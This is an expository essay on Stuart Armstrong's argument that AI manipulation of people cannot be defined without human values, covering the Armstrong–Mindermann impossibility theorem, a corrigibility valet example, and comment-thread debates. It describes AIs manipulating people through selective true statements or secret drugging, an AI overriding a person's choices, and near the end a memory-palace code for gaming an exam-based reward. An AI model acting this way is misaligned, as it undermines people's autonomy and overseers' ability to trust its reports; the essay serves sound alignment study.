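# Stuart Armstrong on whether an AI can learn human values without manipulating people

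## Value learning, the no-free-lunch theorem and the question put to Armstrong

Value learning is an approach to AI design in which a system infers what people want from evidence, such as their behaviour or their answers to questions, instead of receiving a fixed goal. It is appealing because goals are hard to write down. *What is ambitious value learning?* explains that even small errors in a written specification can lead to bad results, whereas machine learning is good at using data to pick one hypothesis out of a vast number. In the ambitious version, the AI learns an explicit utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) from human behaviour and then maximises it. In one proposal, quoted in the reference entry *value learning*, the agent considers a pool of possible utility functions, gives each a probability based on what has happened so far, and acts on the weighted average.

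Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, had already written about one hazard of value learning. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) pointed out that an agent due to acquire new values still acts on its current ones, so it may have a motive to manipulate the process that would change them. Manipulation here means objectionable influence on what a person believes, wants or does. In a 2019 post, Armstrong argued that manipulation may have no useful definition that does not already draw on human values, so instructing an agent not to manipulate people may not solve the problem. The post answered a question from David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher. It also followed a theorem by Armstrong and his Oxford colleague Sören Mindermann about how little anyone can infer about a person's values from observation alone.

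### Policies, rewards and planners

The theorem concerns inverse reinforcement learning, a technical form of value learning. A program observes someone's actions and infers a reward function, a numerical score for each action in each situation, that represents what the person wants. This can be more useful than copying the behaviour, because an AI that has inferred the goal could pursue it better than the person does, or in a setting the person has never encountered. Most methods assume that people choose optimally, or optimally with some random noise. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as forgetting things, planning badly and giving in to the same temptation every week. A program that treats all mistakes as random noise will interpret these systematic ones as preferences.

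Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, asked what a program could infer if it assumed nothing about how rational the person is. They first posted the paper in 2017 and revised it until 2019. They presented a version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

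Their model has three parts. A policy, π, is a rule that says which action the person takes in each situation. A reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, so p(R) is the policy of someone with reward function R and planner p. The planner includes everything that affects how the person acts on their reward function, including biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

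Armstrong and Mindermann then make the program's task as easy as they can by supposing that it already knows the person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. Watching the person further would add nothing, and neither would asking questions, since the policy includes the person's answers.

Even so, their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever the reward. Complete knowledge of someone's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. It does limit which planners can be paired with a given reward, but the planner is also unknown to the program. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as a case of Hume's point that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is".

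A person who always picks tea over coffee may like tea and plan well. They may instead like coffee but reliably choose the worst option open to them, or be indifferent and pick tea by rule. The behaviour is identical in all three cases, so observing more choices between tea and coffee would not show which explanation is right.

Suppose an AI has to serve this person, and serves tea with probability q and coffee otherwise. If tea is worth 1 to the person and coffee −1, the best possible score is 1 and the AI's average score is 2q − 1, so it falls short by 2(1 − q). If coffee is worth 1 and tea −1, it falls short by 2q. This shortfall is called regret, and the AI's worst-case regret is the larger of 2q and 2(1 − q). The worst-case regret is 2, the maximum, if the AI always serves tea, and 1, the minimum, if it chooses by tossing a fair coin.

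The same bound holds in general, so the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the largest regret that any policy could incur. Let R be the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies. If the AI's score under R falls in the lower half of that gap, it loses at least half the gap when R is the true reward function, and if the score falls in the upper half, it loses at least that much when the true function is −R, which reverses the sign of every score. By the first theorem, both R and −R fit the person's observed behaviour, so observing the person doesn't lower the bound.

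Armstrong and Mindermann adapted this part from work by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues on agents that receive a false reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a robot that suspects its reward for showering is false. Switching to baking cakes doesn't solve the problem, because the cake reward might be the false one. In both papers, the bound describes a worst case under total ignorance, so an AI with some reasonable starting assumptions might do better.

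Armstrong also explained the result informally in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, with an example closer to manipulation. An agent keeps pressing one of two buttons. Each time an outsider presses a third button, the agent switches to the other of its own two. One can say that the agent wants to press the first button and that the outsider is doing something like coercive brain surgery. One can also say that the agent wanted to press the second all along and the outsider releases it from an irksome obligation, or that the outsider changes which button it enjoys pressing. The agent's full program is only a few lines long and anyone can read it, but it gives no reason to prefer one of these descriptions over the others.

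### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann found that Occam's razor, the usual way to get around a no-free-lunch theorem, does not rule out the contrived-looking hypotheses that their proof relies on, such as one in which the planner ignores its input. Occam's razor gives simple hypotheses more weight, and these are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates an object.

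They call three pairs degenerate, and these correspond to the three accounts of the tea drinker:

- a planner that always takes the highest-scoring action, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that always takes the lowest-scoring action, with that same reward reversed;
- a planner that follows the observed policy regardless, with a reward of zero everywhere.

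The top entry is harmless in the tea example, and is probably what most people would conclude. But it is absurd when applied to a whole life, because it implies that the person wanted to miss every train they missed and lose every game of chess they lost.

Each of these pairs needs only a few lines of code beyond the policy itself. Applying p to R in any compatible pair produces the policy, so the degenerate pairs are at most slightly longer than the simplest compatible pair.

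Reversing the reward also adds little complexity. Let −p be the planner that flips the sign of any reward it receives and then proceeds as p would. The two reversals in the pair (−p, −R) cancel, so the pair produces the same behaviour as (p, R). The programs for the two pairs differ in length by roughly a couple of minus signs. A preference for simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to choose what a person wants over the exact opposite.

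All this depends on the language in which the programs are written. Somebody could design a language in which a sensible description of human wants takes one symbol and a minus sign takes a million. The formal results apply to languages that Armstrong and Mindermann call reasonable, in which the few operations that build the degenerate pairs take few symbols. Ordinary programming languages easily meet this condition. If a language failed it in a way that helped, its designer would have had to build information about human values into it beforehand.

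Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible pair is a good deal more complex than the degenerate ones. This claim has weaker support, and they describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative. One argument is that a sensible pair has to include the size of each bias. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need such numbers for every situation, while in the degenerate pairs the corresponding number is the same everywhere. Another argument is that people disagree about what counts as irrational. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in one study of a standard puzzle about risky choices, subjects changed their minds about which answer was rational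 after hearing an argument. A sensible pair would therefore contain information about whoever drew it up, in addition to the information in the behaviour.

This argument has a gap. Human behaviour is enormously complex, and if brains contain something like a reward and a planner, the shortest program for the behaviour might use them. The sensible pair would then be close to the simplest. But the degenerate pairs and the reversed pair would still be close to it in length, because those results hold whichever pair is simplest. A difference of a few symbols would be a weak basis for decisions that affect a person's interests.

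Rohin Shah, who introduced Armstrong's informal version for a series of posts on value learning, wrote that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It does not clearly extend to the many other ways machine-learning engineers penalise complicated models, though Shah thought it suggestive. Armstrong and Mindermann do cover complexity measures that also count running time, and reach much the same result with some extra conditions.

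### Normative assumptions

People judge each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what counts as a person's values, or as a mistake, that observation cannot supply. They call these normative assumptions. Earlier successes in the field relied on them too. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred simulated agents' tastes in restaurants from their routes around a small grid. Some of these agents would give in to temptation when near a doughnut shop. The researchers' program chose among six planners, none of which would deliberately seek out the restaurant it liked least. Armstrong and Mindermann do not fault the work for this, since some such restriction is unavoidable.

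They use a game of poker to sketch one assumption of their own. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and she decides to call. She may want to win the money and be calling because the odds favor her. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and be calling because his confidence suggests that he has the tens. In this hand the two aims are exact opposites but lead to the same move. Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head could tell which aim she had by checking whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But that person would have to assume that the part of the procedure that looks like an estimate of winning really is one.

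People still disagree about how much must be assumed. One commenter on Armstrong's informal post gave the example of picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He argued that this single case rules out the reversed reward, and that enough obvious cases should narrow the field to something usable. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but that a great many wrong ones remain. Adding enough cases to exclude them all would amount to writing out the right answer by hand. The commenter never conceded that simple constraints would fall short, and neither of them had a worked-out set of constraints to test. However, the sandwich example rules out the reversed reward only for someone who already assumes that people do not want to stab themselves, which is a normative assumption, though an easy one to grant.

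### Krueger's proposal and Armstrong's reply

In December 2018 Armstrong described a discussion at a recent AI safety unconference, a small, informal discussion meeting. (The organisers later held more of them, and *ai safety unconference neurips 2022* includes a line of praise from Armstrong.) Krueger wanted to test whether debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, could produce AIs that do what people want. At one point Krueger proposed assuming that the problem of defining human values was solved, so that the group could move on to whether a debating AI could safely put the definition into practice.

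Armstrong objected in *Assuming we've solved X, could we do Y* with an analogy from 1933, the year Leó Szilárd conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose worried researchers had asked whether anyone could build a bomb, assuming the problem of chain reactions was solved. If "solved" means that detailed and workable plans exist, the answer is trivially yes. If it means only that some collection of matter will sustain a chain reaction, the assumption is almost useless, and all the work is still to be done.

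The same ambiguity affected the assumption about values. The group had imagined human values as whatever people would answer if they could ponder a question for thousands of years. But an AI might coerce or trick people into the answers it prefers, so the conditions under which they ponder matter. If the definition doesn't cover trickery, anyone who wants to use debate still has to work out what trickery is, and the assumption hasn't helped them. If the definition does cover trickery, it already solves much of the implementation problem. In the extreme case, where human values are already written as computer code with every contradiction resolved, the only remaining question is "can the AI run code?"

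Armstrong suggested two more careful ways to make assumptions. The first is to suppose that researchers have an algorithm that takes ten years to compute the verdict people would reach if they debated a question for a thousand years. Researchers could then ask separately whether a faster program can approximate the algorithm's output and whether that output is a good definition of human values. The second is to assume only features of human values that hardly anyone would dispute, such as that the extinction of all intelligent life is undesirable, and to check whether the results of debate would be consistent with them.

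Krueger replied in the comments that he had a different concern. Debate belongs to a family of schemes in which helper AIs inform human judgments. He described these schemes as meant to reproduce the verdicts of a decision process that people trust, without changing them, in seconds instead of billions of years. His example of such a process was one person deliberating for as long as they like, which he considered a reasonable place to start but not a perfect target. He was troubled that nobody can check the fast version on the hard questions, because there are no answers from the slow process to compare it with. Researchers can train on questions that people settle quickly and hope that the results carry over, but he had called the session to look for a better approach.

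He illustrated the worry with two copies of himself. Copy A makes a decision with the help of AI advisers, and copy B makes the same decision alone. If they disagreed, Krueger was more inclined to trust B, since the advisers might have had an undesirable influence on A. The disagreement alone does not show which copy went wrong, because good advice would also have led A to decide differently from B. Treating it as a warning sign requires some idea of which influences are undesirable, which Armstrong said the assumption had left out.

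Another commenter doubted that the schemes could reproduce long deliberation at all, because human reflection might depend on brain processes that nobody can inspect, in which case the helpers could not learn them. Krueger answered that the human stays in charge and can always ignore the helpers. He conceded that without unlimited time the work would have to be divided, and that some problems might not divide well.

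Krueger concluded from the discussion that it is useful to disentangle an idealised process that defines what people want from a means of approximating it. In the theorem's terms, long deliberation is a normative assumption. It stipulates that what people would say after enough thought is what they want, which their behaviour alone could not establish. Armstrong agreed that the separation was useful, but added that the two "can't be fully disentangled… yet". Krueger asked why not. He remembered Armstrong mainly doubting that anyone could specify long deliberation fully enough to deal with deception and manipulation, including by an AI that interferes with the deliberation itself. Krueger thought it reasonable, at least for the sake of discussion, to assume that manipulation can in principle be specified in some "non-terrible" way, and he asked whether Armstrong disagreed. Armstrong answered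 in the 2019 post.

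## Armstrong's case that manipulation cannot be defined without human values

Armstrong's answer was tentative. He wrote that he had changed his mind, and now suspected that nobody could specify manipulation in a way that leads to "useful disentanglement". To disentangle manipulation from human values would be to define it without any information about what people value. His argument is informal and has five steps:

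1. Almost any AI has a reason to influence people. If it needs someone to do something for it, it has a reason to influence their actions. If its goal includes people's mental states, it has a reason to influence those directly. A friendly AI would have such a goal, since it would at least want people to be happy and not miserable.
2. Designers therefore cannot count on the motive being absent. They would have to forbid manipulation, and to do that they must be able to tell it from explanation.
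3. The methods are the same. A well-meaning AI that knows more than its listener will simplify, leave out details (even some that are arguably relevant) and stress whatever helps the listener to follow. So will a clever manipulator.
4. Truthfulness does not separate them either. A speaker can manipulate someone with true statements alone, and even with the whole truth, by choosing the order in which to present it.
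5. The only difference left is whether the listener ends up understanding the situation better. This is hard to measure, and designers who reward an AI for it are making the AI aim at particular mental states.

Armstrong does not say explicitly where human values enter these steps. They most likely enter in judging what is relevant, because whether an omission is harmless depends on what the listener is trying to decide and what they care about.

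### Two meanings of "manipulate"

Armstrong begins by using "manipulation" very broadly, describing an AI that wants people to be happy, and acts on it, as trying to manipulate them. When he asks whether designers could rule manipulation out, he must mean something objectionable, since nobody wants to rule out all influence. By the end he has returned to the broad sense, saying that designers who reward an AI for improving people's understanding are rewarding it "for manipulating us". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the evolutionary psychologist David Buss and his colleagues use the word more or less as a synonym for influence, while in ordinary speech it usually expresses disapproval.

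The last step is true but harmless in the broad sense. A doctor who wants a patient to understand the risks of an operation is aiming at a mental state, and no one objects. The last step doesn't follow in the narrow sense, because aiming at understanding is not objectionable in itself. Armstrong nearly concedes this when he adds that people usually judge manipulation by its means, not its end result.

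A weaker version of the argument still holds. An AI rewarded for a result has a reason to use whatever means work, so rewarding understanding does not rule out bad means. If good explainers and manipulators use the same techniques, designers can't rule out bad means by listing techniques either. The argument's first step also needs to be weakened, because a reason to influence someone becomes a reason to do it objectionably only where the objectionable way is easier or works better. That is probably common, but Armstrong does not argue for it in the post.

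### Steering people with true statements

A well-known experiment provides an example of people being misled by the truth, which the post lacks. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil and colleagues asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some respondents read about their chances of living and others about their chances of dying. In all three groups, those who read about their chances of living found surgery considerably more attractive.

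Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, give the figures that respondents saw and the choices that some of them made:

| Of 100 patients | Survival wording | Mortality wording |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 survive treatment; 68 alive at one year, 34 at five | 10 die in treatment; 32 dead at one year, 66 at five |
| Radiation | 100 survive treatment; 77 alive at one year, 22 at five | 0 die in treatment; 23 dead at one year, 78 at five |
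| Respondents choosing radiation | 18% of 247 | 44% of 336 |

The two columns contain the same facts. Surgery carries an immediate risk of death but gives better odds after five years. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems a bigger gain than raising survival from 90% to 100%. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible to the wording than patients. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports a smaller overall difference for the 1982 study, with 75% choosing surgery under the survival wording and 58% under the mortality wording. Tversky and Kahneman's percentages cover only 583 of the 1,153 respondents, which may explain the discrepancy.

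A surgeon who knows about this effect and wants a patient to have the operation can steer the patient toward it just by talking about survival. The experiment varied the wording, whereas Armstrong was writing about the selection and order of facts, but it supports the same conclusion, that checking each sentence for truth would not detect the steering.

Macchi and Zulato repeated the study with 150 students in Milan and found an even larger effect, with 81.3% choosing surgery under the survival wording and 20% under the mortality wording. But many who read the mortality wording said something was wrong with the numbers. They had taken 10, 32 and 66 as separate groups of deaths, which makes 108 deaths among 100 patients. The researchers then reworded the mortality version to say that 10 patients die during treatment, 22 *more* by one year and 34 *more* by five years. The effect disappeared,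 with 73.3% choosing surgery under the survival wording and 71.1% under the mortality wording.

Macchi and Zulato acknowledge that misreading is only one possible explanation. If people did misread the original mortality wording, it worked by giving them a false belief, and a test of understanding would have revealed this. The researchers ran such a test in a further study of 430 people, all of whom read about deaths, by asking whether the numbers were correct. With the original wording, 51.8% said the numbers were wrong, compared with 11.4% for the clearer wording.

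So understanding may be easier to measure than Armstrong suggests, at least where there is a right answer, such as 66 deaths. It is harder to measure whether a patient has understood which numbers matter. More than a quarter of the students who read the clearer version still chose radiation. In the larger study, most people who chose it gave its short-term advantage as their reason. Suppose a surgeon reports every figure but dwells on survival after five years. That emphasis suits a patient who wants as many years as possible, but not one who mainly wants to be alive for a daughter's wedding in the spring. Both patients may believe all the correct numbers, so judging the surgeon's emphasis requires knowing what the patient values.

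### Markers that Armstrong does not consider

Armstrong considers technique, truthfulness and understanding as markers of manipulation. Even if all three fail, other markers might work, and philosophers have proposed several. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition seems not to depend on human values, since whether someone noticed an influence is a question of fact. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people commonly call nagging and guilt trips manipulation, although both are hard not to notice.

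Other philosophers describe manipulation as trickery that leaves its target with a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or too much attention to something of little relevance. This account covers guilt trips, but applying it requires human values to judge which emotions are suitable and which considerations are relevant. Still others count pressure short of coercion as manipulation, which covers nagging but not deceit. Shlomo Cohen argues that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will work. Cohen sees clear cases of manipulation and clear cases of other influence, with no sharp boundary between them.

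Armstrong reaches much the same view about manipulation and explanation. But a value-agnostic rule could still be useful without a definition that fits every ordinary use of "manipulation". A designer might accept a rule against hidden influence, even if it let an AI nag people.

An example from the philosopher Hugh Breakey bears directly on the claim that explainers and manipulators use the same techniques. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2023), Anna defends her strongly pro-choice position on abortion to Bob. She leaves out some true facts about fetal development that would make him wary of her position, because she thinks they would mislead him. Her arguments are sound as far as she can tell, and she sincerely believes her conclusion. Breakey counts this as manipulation if Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to hold the facts back, but not if she merely puts her best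 arguments first or runs out of time.

A transcript might look the same in each case, but Anna's reason for the omission differs, so two speakers can use the same technique and still differ in a way that matters. But some of what Armstrong regards as good explanation also counts as manipulation under Breakey's test. Armstrong's well-meaning AI plays down things that "will just confuse you", and Anna might describe the facts she kept from Bob the same way. Whether the AI is manipulating its listener would depend on whether it wants them to reach a particular conclusion. Breakey notes that a long or repeated discussion eventually provides a chance to mention the missing fact, so the AI could not keep citing lack of time.

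### The valet and the billionaire's will

Armstrong had taken a different approach to the problem in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018). Corrigibility is roughly an AI's disposition to help its user while leaving the user in control. His example is a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums to help him decide, but he won't have time to look through them all. The valet could skew the will by putting good or bad pictures of one grandnephew on top. A better valet would bring a representative selection, or ask what the billionaire wants to base the decision on and choose photos accordingly.

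In a harder version of Armstrong's example, the billionaire says that he cares only about whether his grandnephews were kind, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. Armstrong asks whether the valet should coax him and, if that fails, whether he should select photos with flattery in mind anyway. If only very manipulative conversation would bring out the admission, the valet would have to manipulate the billionaire to learn what he wants. In another version, the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he underestimates his decline and has a false picture of his younger self. An instruction to keep the user in control does not settle whether the valet should defer to the man as he is, as he was, or as he imagines he was.

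In another version, the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, so he asks the valet to teach him. The valet could steer him towards effective altruism (a movement that looks for the ways of giving that do the most good), get him to focus on administrative costs, or appeal to his emotions. Each approach fits his initial views, but each would leave him with different values. He might well be happy with the result in every case, so asking him afterwards would not show whether the valet had manipulated him.

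This version adds a difficulty to the one in the 2019 post. The surgeon needs to know values the patient already has, but the billionaire's values about charity are partly a product of the explanation. Even a definition of manipulation based on everything the billionaire now values would therefore not determine what the valet should do.

Armstrong then contrasts judging the valet by its methods with judging it by outcomes. Bad methods, such as tricks, threats, emotional abuse and slanted information, are fairly easy to list, and Armstrong finds it very plausible that an AI could learn from examples to avoid them. But forbidding them is pointless if the AI can get the same result by more agreeable means, and no list would be complete if it could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour's conversation. Armstrong concludes that one has to judge the outcome, by comparing what the person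 now does, believes and values with some ideal version of what they should. This requires the AI to work out the person's true values, and he asks why it should not then pursue those values directly.

Armstrong allows that the AI might need only a range of acceptable outcomes, but thinks it would still have to do almost all the work of learning human values. He offers little support for "almost all". We need hardly any theory of value to see that something has gone wrong if the billionaire leaves everything to the valet. But a range wide enough to need so little information would leave the valet plenty of room to steer the outcome within it.

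The 2019 post adds the objection that judging by outcomes gives the AI a mental state to aim at. Paul Christiano, whose idea of corrigibility Armstrong was criticising, replied in 2018 that one can also ask what the AI is trying to achieve.

### The link to the no-free-lunch theorem

Armstrong does not cite his theorem with Mindermann in the post. The link between the two is a reconstruction based on an appendix to the theorem's paper, where Armstrong and Mindermann use their model to describe manipulation. In the model, a person's policy includes what they do when someone has drugged, deceived or coerced them. For any planner and reward function R that together fit the policy, an AI "overrides" R when it puts the person in a situation where their policy does badly by R, as measured by the person's regret.

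Armstrong gave an example in which an AI can either secretly inject someone with heroin or leave them alone. If it leaves them alone, they choose a feast, and if it injects them, they choose more heroin. Suppose first that the person wants the kind of enjoyment most people would call genuine, and that a feast is worth 1/2 and heroin 0. The injection leaves them with 0 instead of 1/2, so the AI has overridden their reward function.

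Now suppose that they want genuine enjoyment when sober but raw pleasure once injected, and that heroin gives a pleasure of 1. After the injection they get 1, the best available, whereas the feast was worth only 1/2. The AI has not overridden what they want, and has left them better off. Both accounts fit the person's behaviour exactly.

The theorem makes this problem general, because behaviour cannot rule out any reward function. If a person's reward is 1 for whatever they do, they never fall short, even when drugged, so nothing an AI does to them counts as manipulation. If the reward is -1 instead, they always do badly, and everything the AI does counts as manipulation. An AI that knew how people behave in every situation, manipulated or not, would therefore still need a normative assumption to know which of its own actions were manipulative. This is a precise version of Armstrong's thesis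 for this definition of manipulation.

Armstrong also suggested a test that does not require identifying R, which is whether a person would behave differently if they wanted different things. A merely incompetent person would, while a person injected with heroin would choose heroin whatever they wanted. But the test depends on the person's planner, which cannot be identified from behaviour either.

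The appendix definition also matches the ordinary idea imperfectly. It has no natural zero point, so an AI that fails to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding their reward function. Brain surgery that made them pursue R perfectly would not count. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

The theorem concerns an AI that observes a fixed policy, whereas manipulating someone means changing something about them or their situation. Armstrong and Mindermann fit manipulation into the model by treating a drugged person as following the same policy in a different situation. One could instead say that the drug replaces one policy with another, and define manipulation by comparing the two policies or by looking at how the AI produced the change. The theorem does not rule out such a definition, which need not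 mention R. The definition would still have to distinguish manipulation from explanation, which also changes what people do, and the theorem has no bearing on whether it could.

The theorem also does not show how much anyone would have to assume. To settle the heroin case, it is enough to assume that a secret injection does not change what is good for a person.

### Partial remedies

Armstrong did not think the situation was hopeless, and he first suggested banning certain manipulative practices. There may be no boundary between manipulation and explanation, but extreme manipulation is clearly different from explanation, and he thought that ruling it out "can help (or maybe not)". He expected a ban to help most if the AI's capability was limited, because the AI would then have to resort to behaviour that is less likely to be manipulative. Capability matters because a ban on threats does little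 to restrain a system that, as in the example of the pleasant hour's conversation, never needs to threaten anyone.

He also suggested bringing the AI's values closer to people's own. The closer they are, the less manipulation the AI will need, and the milder it will be. He thought that some agreement on values, a ban on specific practices and perhaps some physical constraints might make it possible to build an AI that is very unlikely to manipulate people much. He took a similar view of attempts to build AIs that have little impact on the world.

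The appendix gives a reason to be cautious about relying on shared values. If an AI's goal is exactly the person's own R, but the person pursues R imperfectly, the AI can score higher by taking over the person's choices than by leaving the person alone. Other researchers had argued that a robot serving human preferences should not blindly obey an irrational human, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as the darker side of that argument. With shared values, the outcome would be better for the person as measured by R, but the person would not remain in control.

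The AI must know something about human values before designers can safely let it learn from people it can influence. Rough knowledge might be enough to begin with, but Armstrong does not say how rough it could be.

In *The limits of corrigibility* he had listed some tools for this interim stage. Designers could make an AI indifferent to certain effects on people, so that it has no motive to bring them about. They could also train it to give accurate and informative answers, or use other AIs to reveal what is wrong with an outcome it proposes. He thought these measures would, at best, make an AI's influence on people a random walk instead of a push towards a goal. He called them "training wheels" for AIs that advise people while they work out an adequate account of human values.

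## Replies in the comments on the post

### True information that leads to a worse choice

Krueger, who evidently wrote one of the replies, said he had claimed only that a specification of manipulation plausibly exists, which is his starting assumption about any human concept. He found it equally plausible that none exists, that the specification is too complex to grasp, or that people use one word for several conflicting ideas. He thought Armstrong had shown that naive attempts to specify manipulation fail, but that it would be much harder to argue that every attempt must fail.

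This is fair, since the post considers only a few possible markers. Armstrong could grant that a specification exists that draws on a full account of human values. But Krueger wanted to set manipulation aside while he studied how to approximate long deliberation, and he could not do that with such a specification.

Krueger also objected that better understanding is not enough to rule out manipulation. His counterexample is a two-armed bandit, a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses between two slot machines without knowing their average payouts. The person expects the first machine to pay 1 on average and the second 2, but the true averages are 1/2 and 2/3. Both estimates are too high but in the right order, so the person plays the better machine. Somebody then shows them a lot of true results from the second machine and none from the first. They learn that the second machine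 pays about 2/3, still believe the first pays 1, and switch to the worse machine.

Krueger gave both estimates a variance of 1. If single payouts have the same variance and the results shown average 2/3, the person's estimate for the second machine after n results is (2 + 2n/3)/(1 + n). This is 1 after three results and 14/15 after four, when the person switches. From then on they lose 1/6 per play on average. Yet their beliefs are more accurate than before, because their error about the second machine has shrunk from 4/3 to 4/15 and their error about the first has not changed.

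Someone who can keep playing soon recovers. One average payout from the first machine lowers its estimate from 1 to 3/4, which is below 14/15, so they go back to the second. Even if they had seen thousands of results from the second machine, two average payouts from the first would be enough to make them switch back. The harm lasts when people choose only once, as when they agree to an operation.

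Krueger argued that doing this to someone on purpose should count as manipulation. Some of Macchi and Zulato's students seem to have misread a number, but nobody in Krueger's example does. An examiner could still detect the problem by asking which machine pays more, but would have to know that the person cares about payouts rather than, say, which machine is more fun to play. So Krueger's example supports Armstrong's conclusion, although Krueger was correcting a step in the argument for it.

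### Teachers, truth and values

Another commenter pointed out that, by Armstrong's definitions, a teacher who wants a student to understand something is manipulating the student. The commenter also doubted that understanding is so hard to measure, since teachers seem to manage it.

Armstrong replied that some groups, most prominently religious ones, regard secular schooling as indoctrination. He thought a line could be drawn between teaching and indoctrination, but that people have to use part of their values to draw it. This doesn't answer the point about measurement, because a parent who objects to a biology lesson may still agree that the exam accurately measures what the children learned. It is a better answer to the suggestion that teaching is obviously innocent.

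The commenter then argued that truth does not depend on anyone's values. If so, there may be clean mathematical methods for sharing truth that also do not depend on values. For example, an AI could share the facts the student would find most interesting or surprising, without aiming at any particular mental state.

Other participants replied that the selection of facts depends on values. Nobody can learn everything, so a person's true beliefs are either a random sample or the product of some goal. Any simplified picture of the world also sacrifices accuracy on some points for accuracy on others. The facts themselves are still not a matter of preference. Armstrong distinguished facts from values by contrasting the value claim that sex before marriage is a sin with the factual claim that sex can lead to pregnancy.

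But Armstrong thought that people's beliefs and values are entangled, and that greater understanding tends to come with a more individualist outlook and less respect for traditional practices and group identities. He mostly welcomed these changes, but he called them changes in values and could see why others would object. The commenter asked whether he also rejected coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that the future should follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, even where that differs from what they value now. Armstrong said that he had been criticising it for years, particularly the extrapolation.

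### Value of information

The commenter had also suggested a more exact criterion. An AI with a rough model of someone's beliefs and preferences could estimate the value of information, meaning how much better the person can expect to choose after learning a fact, and pass on the most valuable facts. This would avoid a flaw in rewarding the AI when a student presses a button marked "maximally interesting", because a fact that caused an epileptic fit might get the button pressed.

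Krueger apparently had three objections. First, the criterion seems to count any failure to provide sufficiently useful information as manipulation. Second, someone who passes on a true fact that only makes the listener sadder has not obviously manipulated them, an example Krueger credited to Mati Roy. Third, usefulness is a matter of degree, while manipulation seemed to him to be a difference in kind.

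His third objection was that the value of information depends on the listener's beliefs. By those beliefs it can never be negative, but the speaker may know that the information will leave the listener worse off. In the slot-machine example, the person would expect to gain about 0.08 on the next play from learning the second machine's exact average, because it might turn out to be lower than the first machine's. In fact, the information leaves them 1/6 worse off.

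A participant answered that nobody should seek out information they expect to do them net harm, and that the measure has to be subjective because value is subjective. Knowing whether a cake contains chocolate, for example, is worth more to someone who loves chocolate. Krueger replied that this was beside the point, since he was asking how one agent should decide what to tell *another*. He said the speaker could instead calculate how the information would change the listener's prospects, but he disliked that definition too.

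That alternative handles the slot machines, since a speaker who knows both true averages would foresee the loss. But both versions depend on the listener's preferences, as the chocolate example shows. So the most exact proposal in the thread is not the value-neutral way of sharing truth that the commenter set out to find. Still, it needs only one person's rough preferences about the decision at hand, which is far less than a theory of human values.

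### Explanation by examination

The commenter's last suggestion drew on computer security. Engineers can block a list of known threats and allow everything else, or allow a list of approved things and block everything else. The second approach is usually safer, so the commenter was more optimistic about specifying what it means to explain something than about specifying every improper way to influence someone.

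Armstrong replied that he thought explanation could be defined, but he was not confident that "explanation with no manipulation" could be. He linked to an item on the Intelligent Agent Forum, almost certainly his own *True understanding comes from passing exams* (2017), which he had cross-posted there. That post begins with the point that an AI's true statements may be useless. For example, an AI may truthfully say that a plan will reduce cancer when the plan works by killing everyone, or it may make a precise statement about protein ratios that means nothing even to an expert.

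Armstrong proposed to reward the AI when a person it has taught passes an exam:

1. Two AIs start with the same beliefs about some subject. Designers assemble a vast set of yes-or-no questions that are close to 50–50 on those beliefs, and include the negation of every question, so that always answering "no" does no better than guessing.
2. The first AI receives new evidence and talks to the person about what it has learned.
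3. The designers draw one question at random. The first AI does not know in advance which it will be, and the set is too large for anyone to memorise the answers.
4. The second AI puts the question into words that the person can follow. It has not seen the new evidence and never sees or hears the person, so it cannot give the answer away.
5. The person answers, and both AIs receive a reward if the answer is right.

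To save time, the exam would take place only occasionally and without warning, so the first AI would always have to teach as if one were coming.

One reader proposed a way to cheat in which the first AI could compress its advice into a short code and have the person memorise it as a memory palace, an imagined building with an object in each place. The second AI would then translate a question about proteins into something like "is the third object in the memory palace a warm color", which the person would answer correctly without understanding anything.

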